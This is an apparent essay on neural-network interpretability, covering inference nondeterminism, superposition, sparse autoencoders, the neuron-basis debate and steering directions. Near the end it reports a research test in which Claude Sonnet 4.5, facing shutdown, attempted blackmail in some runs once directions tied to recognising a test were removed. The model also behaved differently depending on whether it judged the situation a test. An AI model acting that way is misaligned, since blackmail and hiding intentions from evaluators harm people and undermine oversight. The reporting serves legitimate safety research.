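In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

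The differences start with rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1008 to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in batches of varying size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and combine the results, which changes the order. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size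 as the largest source of the problem.

The best evidence for Thinking Machines Lab's explanation comes from rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. When the researchers changed them so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. Engineers had often blamed cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab rejects this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time.

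Rounding can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost level. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the exact scores of the two leading tokens, and rounding can shift each score by at most $\delta$, then the order of addition cannot change the winner as long as

$$s_1 - s_2 > 2\delta$$

The weights and the prompt explain why "Queens" and "New York City" were almost equally likely. Both correctly describe Feynman's birthplace. The order in which numbers were added explains why eight answers used the less common wording. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so larger differences can follow.

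Such small discrepancies can also ruin training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and a training program adjusts the weights according to how good the answers are. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them often round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's performance collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two calculations identical to the last bit.

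### A fault in the compiler

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for the same quality on all three so that users can ignore the hardware. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how Anthropic fell short of this aim in August and early September 2025, when users complained of worse answers.

Anthropic found three separate faults. A routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English prompts. The third fault was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips.

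The history of this last fault begins in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. This happened because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding another bug. An operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on whether debugging tools were on.

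Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected that the bug also affected two other models, but could not reproduce it on one of them, Sonnet 4. The company's usual evaluations did not detect the decline that users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

None of the three faults was in the weights. Even if a researcher had found a feature that represents Thai, it would not have explained why a Thai word appeared in an English answer. A more detailed study of the chips would not have explained the routing error either, because the requests had gone to the wrong servers.

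### When to go down a level

Every higher-level description leaves out details on the assumption that they make no difference. These cases suggest that, in general, we need a lower-level description to explain a network's behaviour when the omitted details do make a difference. The order in which numbers are added matters when two tokens have nearly equal scores, and the compiler matters when it drops a token that the sampling method should keep. Rounding mattered in the training runs that Prieto and colleagues studied, because it made the measured error exactly zero when the true error was not.

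We usually need to go down only to the level where the fault lies. Batch size and the order of addition explain the 80 answers about Feynman without any measurement of transistor voltages. We also need the higher-level description to recognise a fault. A chip running badly compiled code may be working exactly as its makers intended, and dropping the most probable token is an error only because the operation is supposed to keep it.

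The rule doesn't cover every use of lower levels. A smaller Qwen model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the new kernels and 26 seconds with the standard software. To explain that difference, we have to talk about cores and how the software divides up the work, even though nothing has broken down. The lower level can also explain why the higher-level description works, as Sober said of Putnam's peg.

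A simulation that included the batch sizes and the order of every addition would reproduce all 1,000 answers, including the eight exceptions. A reductionist may therefore argue that the lower level should take priority, because it covers both the normal cases and the failures. This is right for prediction, but the simulation would also include all the rounding in the first 102 tokens, even though that rounding didn't change any words.

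## Neurons or learned features

When Jonas and Kording disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, they found that the transistors were too small to have jobs such as adding two numbers. Neurons may be the wrong parts to use in explaining a trained network, but for a different reason. From about 2020, many interpretability researchers came to believe that a single neuron often does several unrelated jobs. They thought the real units were features, which are properties of the input that a network represents as directions across many neurons. In autumn 2026, one of the people who had spread this belief argued that it was largely a mistake. If he is right, a reductionist can explain a network using parts its specification already lists.

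### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If this neuron fires, we can't tell from that alone whether the image shows a cat or a car. A neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

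In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their hypothesis is that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines superposition as representing $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, where $n$ is larger than $m$. The toy model takes a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, each of which records how strongly one feature is present. It squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the original:

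$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature. The entries of $W^TW$ measure how much these directions overlap, and the constants $b$ can cancel some of the resulting interference.

The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. Let $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first feature is present, $h$ is 1 and the output is (1, 0). If only the second is present, $h$ is −1 and the output is (0, 1). Both outputs match the inputs. But if both features are present, $h$ is 0 and the output is (0, 0), so the network loses both.

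How well sharing works depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and always at strength 1. The shared scheme then has an average squared error of $2p^2$. Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing $p$ for the second has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is 1%, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 and the alternative 0.0099, about 50 times more. If $p$ is 50%, sharing gives 0.5 and the alternative 0.25. The errors are equal at $p = 1/3$. In the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained, superposition likewise helped when features were rare.

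A network can store five features in two numbers by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If only the first feature is present, the overlaps with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Setting every entry of $b$ to −0.31 removes the overlap with the two neighbours, so the output is 0.69 for the first feature, where it should be 1, and correctly 0 for the rest. If the first and third features are both present, however, their directions add up to a shorter arrow that points along the second. The output is then 0.31 for the second feature, which is absent, and 0 for the first and third. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same risk with an example in which "dog" and "heart", represented at the same time, might be mistaken for "apple".

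Each of the two stored numbers responds to at least four of the five features, so if the numbers were neurons, both would be polysemantic. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features' directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. This happened in the network with two hidden neurons that held $S$ and $c$. Both neurons responded to both quantities, even though there were enough neurons for each quantity to have its own. So finding a neuron that responds to both cats and cars doesn't by itself show that the network lacked room for its features.

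### How to train a sparse autoencoder

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers need a way to find the directions that represent features. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent the first network's activations using a few active units from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model.

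The SAE takes a list of activations $x$ and calculates a strength $f_i$ for every unit in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the units' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = d_0 + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these coefficients to minimise

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,|d_i|$$

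The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt list. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the active units, which pushes most units to zero.

The circle of five features shows what the penalty does. When only the second feature is present, the two stored numbers are 0.31 and 0.95. A unit that points along the second feature can rebuild them with a strength of 1, while two units that each copy one of the stored numbers need a total strength of 1.26. Training therefore favours the unit that matches the feature, even though nobody specified the feature in advance.

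The same penalty can also make the SAE use a wrong description. When the first and third features are both present, the correct description has a total strength of 2. Describing the same two numbers as a weak case of the second feature takes a total strength of only 0.62, so the penalty is lower and the SAE will use that description instead.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on each token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest dictionary. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the researchers trained the dictionaries only on text.

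The features seemed to be distinct from individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation in the feature. When the researchers used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to assess random samples of features and neurons, the features were clearly more interpretable on average.

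This is good evidence that features and neurons are different units. It is much weaker evidence that the features are the units Claude computes with, because a second network could produce tidy descriptions of the first one's activations without following the steps of its computation. The researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured what the model was doing.

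### Different dictionaries, different features

Researchers choose the number of units in a dictionary, and different choices give different features. This is a reason to doubt that features are parts of the network in the way that neurons are, because a second search for such parts should find the same ones. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, but that a larger share of the units in those dictionaries were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of units were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left roughly 12 million working units out of 34 million.

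Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that a larger dictionary adds entries to a smaller one but also breaks up or recombines existing entries. When they trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's units, a unit for Einstein split into units for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is hard to say which of these descriptions lists the network's own parts. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that dictionaries also differ when the only change is the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights.

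The penalty on total strength causes some of the trouble. Suppose a model represents Paris by adding a direction for "city" to a second direction, at right angles to the first, for what is special about Paris. An SAE could describe this with two units at a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. But a single unit that points midway between the two directions needs a strength of only 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by leaving the "city" unit off whenever the text is about Paris, which researchers call absorption. The "city" unit then responds to Lyon and Marseille but not to Paris, even though the model's representation of Paris includes the "city" direction.

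SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which haven't learned anything, also score well on the usual summary measures of interpretability. One possible explanation is that the structure is already in the text. A random network gives each token its own pattern of activity, so an SAE can find a direction that responds to the word "bridge", and a judge will find that direction easy to describe. Some features from trained models clearly do come from what the model learned, but we can't identify them by their high scores. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues couldn't tell from a RevNet's perfect score whether a model had learned to keep track of a mango.

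Williams and colleagues would reply that different dictionaries may suit different purposes. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools, but it means giving up the stronger claim that features are the true parts of the network and that neurons only show them mixed together.

### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons of SAEs with neurons also used the wrong numbers for the neurons. An MLP layer calculates its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the output it adds to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the comparisons used this output instead of the activations.

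Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from a layer's neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the layer's outputs. This difference is large because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the network's behaviour, whereas one can rotate the residual stream without changing it. Individual neurons therefore have a status that individual numbers in the stream lack.

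Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that adds 6 to August. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". In other sentences of the same form, it could get the answer from the wrong noun. The researchers took 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in the verb, kept the neurons with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activation. Then they measured how well the model did on 40 new pairs.

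Let $m$ be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all neurons averaged})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{all neurons averaged})}$$

If the gap were 4 in the whole model, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness would be 0.95. The researchers also averaged only the circuit and left everything else alone, to check that the ability disappeared. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons had nearly perfect results on both tests. SAE features did no better, and because an SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly, a circuit made of features may need an extra "error term" that nobody can interpret.

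Arora and colleagues then studied questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, including a set that maps the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting these neurons. Anthropic's researchers had earlier used learned features to find similar steps. The 28 neurons that Llama uses to add months and hours are another small group with an identifiable function.

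These tasks are narrow, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for such groups in the same model without choosing the behaviours in advance, and found thousands, for tasks ranging from grammatical agreement and fixed phrases to copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons were both necessary and sufficient, within at least one layer, on 10.3% of new prompts. That is a lot for a method with no hypothesis to guide it, but no group passed both tests on the other prompts, about 90% of the total.

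Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons are easy to understand. A neuron could help with verb agreement and also take part in twenty unrelated tasks, and it would still pass every test on the agreement sentences. To find out whether a neuron has several functions, researchers have to look at everything that makes it fire.

### Are neurons "already clean"?

Nick Cammarata helped discover the cat-and-car neuron and popularise the idea of superposition. On 15 October 2026 he withdrew much of that work in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire. He now says that the neuron responds to a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability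 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

The retrained image networks are more important than a single example, which could be luck. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata made some ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, without changing its size or training data, and now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This should not have worked if the neurons had been polysemantic because the network had too few of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, rather than combining more unrelated things as the superposition hypothesis suggests they should. For example, one neuron might respond to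 many kinds of car, where a larger network would have a neuron for each.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect new things that build on what it already detects. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things. In superposition, by contrast, features share neurons because they rarely occur together, regardless of what they mean.

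His best-known figure concerns a language model, Qwen3-32B, and it counts "poles" rather than neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation is a product of two quantities:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that acts as a gate, leaving large positive numbers almost unchanged and turning large negative ones into nearly zero. If $g \cdot x$ is 5, the activation $a$ is about 9.9 when $u \cdot x$ is 2 and about −9.9 when $u \cdot x$ is −2. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed list of numbers $w$ to the stream, so positive and negative activations, called the neuron's two poles, change the stream in opposite directions.

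Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Each neuron has two poles, so it can have two jobs even if each pole has only one. If the 90% applied independently to the two poles, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at both poles.

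He calls the audit preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis. The figures also depend on how weak a response he counts and on what he treats as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Goodfire sells interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it benefits if people believe that networks are legible. This incentive is a good reason for other people to repeat the audit, though it doesn't justify rejecting the estimate.

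Many readers compared the 90% with a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, in which about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warned that the two figures were not directly comparable. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, with weaker tools and a different standard, and it assessed neurons rather than poles. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. When Cammarata looked at a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with current tools, he judged about 70% to have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Since the model was the same, most of the rise must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

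### What counts as one job?

Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher, saying the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

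Each step in the chain from "Iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense, but with enough such steps a determined reader can connect almost any two things, so the worry about looseness is serious. But a proposed meaning can be tested on new cases. "V shape" predicts that the neuron will respond to the corner of a pool table and ignore a snail's shell, while "cats and cars" predicts neither. Mowshowitz quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

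On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper that the essay had promised. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Research agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A model that read only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
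- **Simulation.** Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Replacing its strong activations with ones guessed from the description undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could undo.
- **Writing new text.** From the description, the agents wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the weakest evidence of these. Most random text is unrelated to a given neuron, so even a vague description will rule it out. Similarly, a photograph of a random street would not have distinguished "V shape" from "cats and cars". The new passages are much better evidence, since it is hard to exceed a neuron's highest recorded activation without knowing what activates it.

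Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. They found that most neurons have either a single kind of role or one that matters far more than the others, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions also work best for strong activations. They justify focusing on these by showing that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

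The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this last test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, still well above the 7.8% that Goodfire's model needed. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, because larger models have so many more of them. A complete explanation of why a model chose one word would therefore have to cover more neurons in a large model than in a small one, even if each neuron was perfectly legible.

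The Hindustan Times reports a related worry from Nanda, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The 2.9% figure can't rule this out, because it is an average over ordinary text, and the activations that matter to a rare plan might hardly affect it. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, is also unconvinced, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

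Some independent support comes from two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), whose *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John".

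This is possible because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same list $w$, whatever made it fire. The list could still mix several concepts, so Shone and Dunlap checked how often a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

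The evidence from autumn 2026 makes it hard to argue that neurons are generally the wrong units for language models, but it doesn't show that they are always the right ones. The clearest gap is the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. A reductionist can describe its state as the sum of what earlier neurons and attention heads have added to it, but that sum may have many terms. Some representations may also be curved or need many dimensions at once, in which case neither single neurons nor single directions would capture them.

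### A legible neuron still needs a description

The dispute over whether to use neurons or learned features is only about the units of explanation. Researchers still have to say what a unit of either kind does, and that may take new concepts.

Some neurons can be described almost entirely in terms from the model's specification. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found makes "John" more likely, and "John" is an entry in the model's list of tokens, just as a quotation mark is. Cammarata describes a different kind of neuron, which tracks the feeling of being proved right when something cheap does its job better than the costly version. People can express that feeling about a kettle or boots, in any language, without using any particular word. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he has found.

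A reductionist can still give the neuron's incoming weights, which determine exactly when it fires. But those weights apply to the residual stream, so using them to predict whether the neuron will fire on a new review of a kettle requires running all the earlier layers. Someone who has a description of what the neuron responds to can make a good guess by reading the review.

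## Populations, geometry and the case for working from the top down

Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. Even if every neuron had a clear function that could be described in just 20 words, the descriptions would total more than nine million words and still wouldn't explain how the neurons work together. Some researchers therefore think it is a mistake to start from small parts, whether neurons or learned features.

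The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott argued this in the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding the neurons and circuits that perform each task.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the claim that AI models are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and weak, nonlinear connections between them. Scientists usually study such systems through higher-level regularities. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to add up what every neuron contributes to a decision. The weights of an advanced model also fill terabytes, so a person probably couldn't hold an explanation of them in mind. They conclude that researchers should start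 from patterns of activity across many neurons and put fewer resources into studying circuits.

Models have huge numbers of components, but it is less clear that each behaviour depends on countless weak connections. A small group of neurons was enough for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, but the search run without a preselected task found no suitable group for most new prompts. Grammatical agreement may be unusually simple, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could be right about most of what a model does.

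The comparison with other sciences is also less one-sided than they suggest. A change to a single letter of one gene causes sickle-cell disease, and doctors could not have discovered that by studying only the health of whole patients. Chris Potts, who harshly criticised Cammarata's essay, defends the field against this kind of scepticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He says that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that AI researchers shouldn't give up when biologists haven't. Mechanistic interpretability is also called "the biology of AI" in a 2025 interview between Robert Wiblin and Neel Nanda.

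A deterministic system can still have no short description, though, and people didn't design the mechanisms that a network acquires in training.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest argument is that if a paragraph could capture everything a model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. This is true of the modular addition network, but we shouldn't expect the same of a language model.

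A short explanation of a language model may still be worth having. We can't compress a telephone directory with a million entries into a paragraph, because the numbers are arbitrary. But we can explain how to find a number in one sentence, because the names are in alphabetical order. A language model also contains a vast number of arbitrary facts, and the way it looks them up may be much simpler than the facts.

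The compression point also counts against explanations that start from the top. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for honesty in a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, its coefficients fill 16 kilobytes, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an explanation could fit into one kilobyte. The label "honesty" is much shorter, but only because it leaves out nearly everything about when activity along the direction rises and falls. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that compressing a model loses the edge cases where risks often arise, and a single direction will usually lose more of these than a detailed circuit. They could answer that the direction only has to help people monitor and control the model, not explain all of it, but mechanistic researchers can say the same about a circuit.

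Hendrycks and Hiscott add that it is only an assumption that networks contain processes a human could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take roughly the opposite position, explicitly hypothesizing that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The clock algorithm shows that some networks do. Neither side can settle by argument how far this extends to large models.

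Even if we accept all their premises, it doesn't quite follow that we should study patterns across many neurons. A direction across many neurons need not introduce new terms, whereas a weather forecast uses terms such as "pressure" and "front" that don't apply to single molecules. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, start from a similar worry but reach the opposite recommendation. They complain that divide-and-conquer approaches don't show how a trained system works as a whole, and they propose mechanistic interpretability as the remedy.

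Working from the top down also has a practical drawback, because researchers usually have to name a concept before they can look for it. For this reason, a commenter in the online discussion *SAE vs. RepE* remains excited about bottom-up methods and hopes for one that finds all of a model's features without researchers having to specify them first.

Critics of mechanistic interpretability also object to its record. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tested it on a different collection of sentences. They also describe a months-long study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, in which researchers found a group of neurons involved in one task, but the group did worse when the task's format changed slightly. They call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". Potts disagrees, and says that the discovery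 of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to the transformer. But he says he has no success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, studying circuits did not help to explain or fix the problem.

These failures are good reasons to test explanations on new data. They are not reasons to exempt directions from the same test.

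### Finding a direction and using it

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead prefer representation engineering, which finds a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept and uses it to read or change the model's behaviour. They say they have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, among other things.

In the simplest version, a researcher writes two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

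$$v = \text{average}(h \text{ with the concept}) - \text{average}(h \text{ without it})$$

To read the concept in a new prompt, they calculate $v \cdot h$. To steer the model, they replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose a layer has just two numbers, which average (3, 2) on cheerful prompts and (−1, 0) on gloomy ones. The difference between these averages gives the direction (4, 2), and adding it makes the model's answers more cheerful. Suppose also that the first number represents only mood and the second only exclamation marks, which happened to be more common in the cheerful prompts. Someone who checked only the mood of the answers would see that the steering worked and call the whole direction "cheerfulness".

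Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how large the irrelevant part of such a direction can be. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tell them about a concept, recorded the residual stream just before it answered, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting direction into a combination of up to 16 simpler directions, each of which makes the model more likely to say a particular word, and a remainder. The combination typically contained only 6–7% of the direction's variance.

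In the main test, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped either a small part of the direction for its chosen item or the remainder with the same part of another item's direction. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

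So about 93% of the direction contributed almost nothing to the effect. That part might represent something about the sport that matters in other tasks, or something about the request used to find the direction. A researcher who swapped only the whole direction would have seen the answer change, but couldn't have known that most of the direction contributed so little.

Steering can also work in a less interesting way than the researcher intends. Gurnee and colleagues gave the same model a test in which company emails show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Without intervention, the model never tried to blackmail him in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed directions associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail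 in 13 of 180. They concluded that recognising the test had helped to restrain it.

Nanda points out a simpler possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Removing those directions may just stop the model from writing words like "test", and without those words it continues a different text. But he expects some real effect to remain, because without the intervention, the model didn't attempt blackmail even in the roughly 52 runs where it hadn't mentioned a test. If leaving out the words produced blackmail 7% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 independent runs would be about 2%. The missing words are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this doesn't show that the directions mean "this is a test".

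### Circuits and populations in the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two views of how the brain produces cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by signals passing between specific neurons in a circuit. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by movement through the space of possible activity patterns of a whole population of neurons, and treats the particular neurons involved as secondary. Barack and Krakauer preferred the Hopfieldian view.

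Rosas and colleagues analysed a Hopfield network in which five overlaps could replace 1,000 neurons. This is what success would look like for that view, but evolution need not produce systems that can be simplified so much.

Evidence from real brains suggests that single neurons can give a misleading picture. Hu and colleagues cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that was selective for the task on its own, yet could still read details of the task from the activity of the remaining population.

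A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 100 neurons fires more in situation A than in situation B, by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. From one neuron, we can guess the situation correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so anyone looking for single neurons that clearly distinguish the situations would discard all 100. But if the noise is independent across neurons, averaging them makes the noise ten times smaller, and we can guess correctly 84% of the time.

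The calculation would be the same if no other part of the brain used the average. Information that a researcher can read from a population may play no part in behaviour. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Population explanations therefore need to be tested with interventions as much as circuit explanations do.

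### When parts fail

One reason to explain a system by its organisation rather than its parts is that the organisation sometimes survives when a part stops working. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, both halves of a region called the anterior lateral motor cortex show preparatory activity. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced one half. The pattern of activity was disturbed, then quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can apparently maintain the plan and help the other recover it.

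Nobody could explain this recovery by describing one half alone. But the researchers found the organisation by silencing particular parts and comparing the results, so the experiment doesn't support studying populations and ignoring their parts.

Neural networks compensate for damage too, as Rushing and Nanda found when they removed attention heads. Some of this compensation can happen without any backup system, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose the standard length is 1 and the first number in the stream counts towards the right answer. A stream of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we remove a head that had added (2, 1), the stream is (4, 7), which has length 8.06 and becomes (0.50, 0.87). If we had still divided by 10, the first number would have fallen to 0.40. Rescaling has therefore made up nearly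 half the loss, although no other component has taken over the missing head's job.

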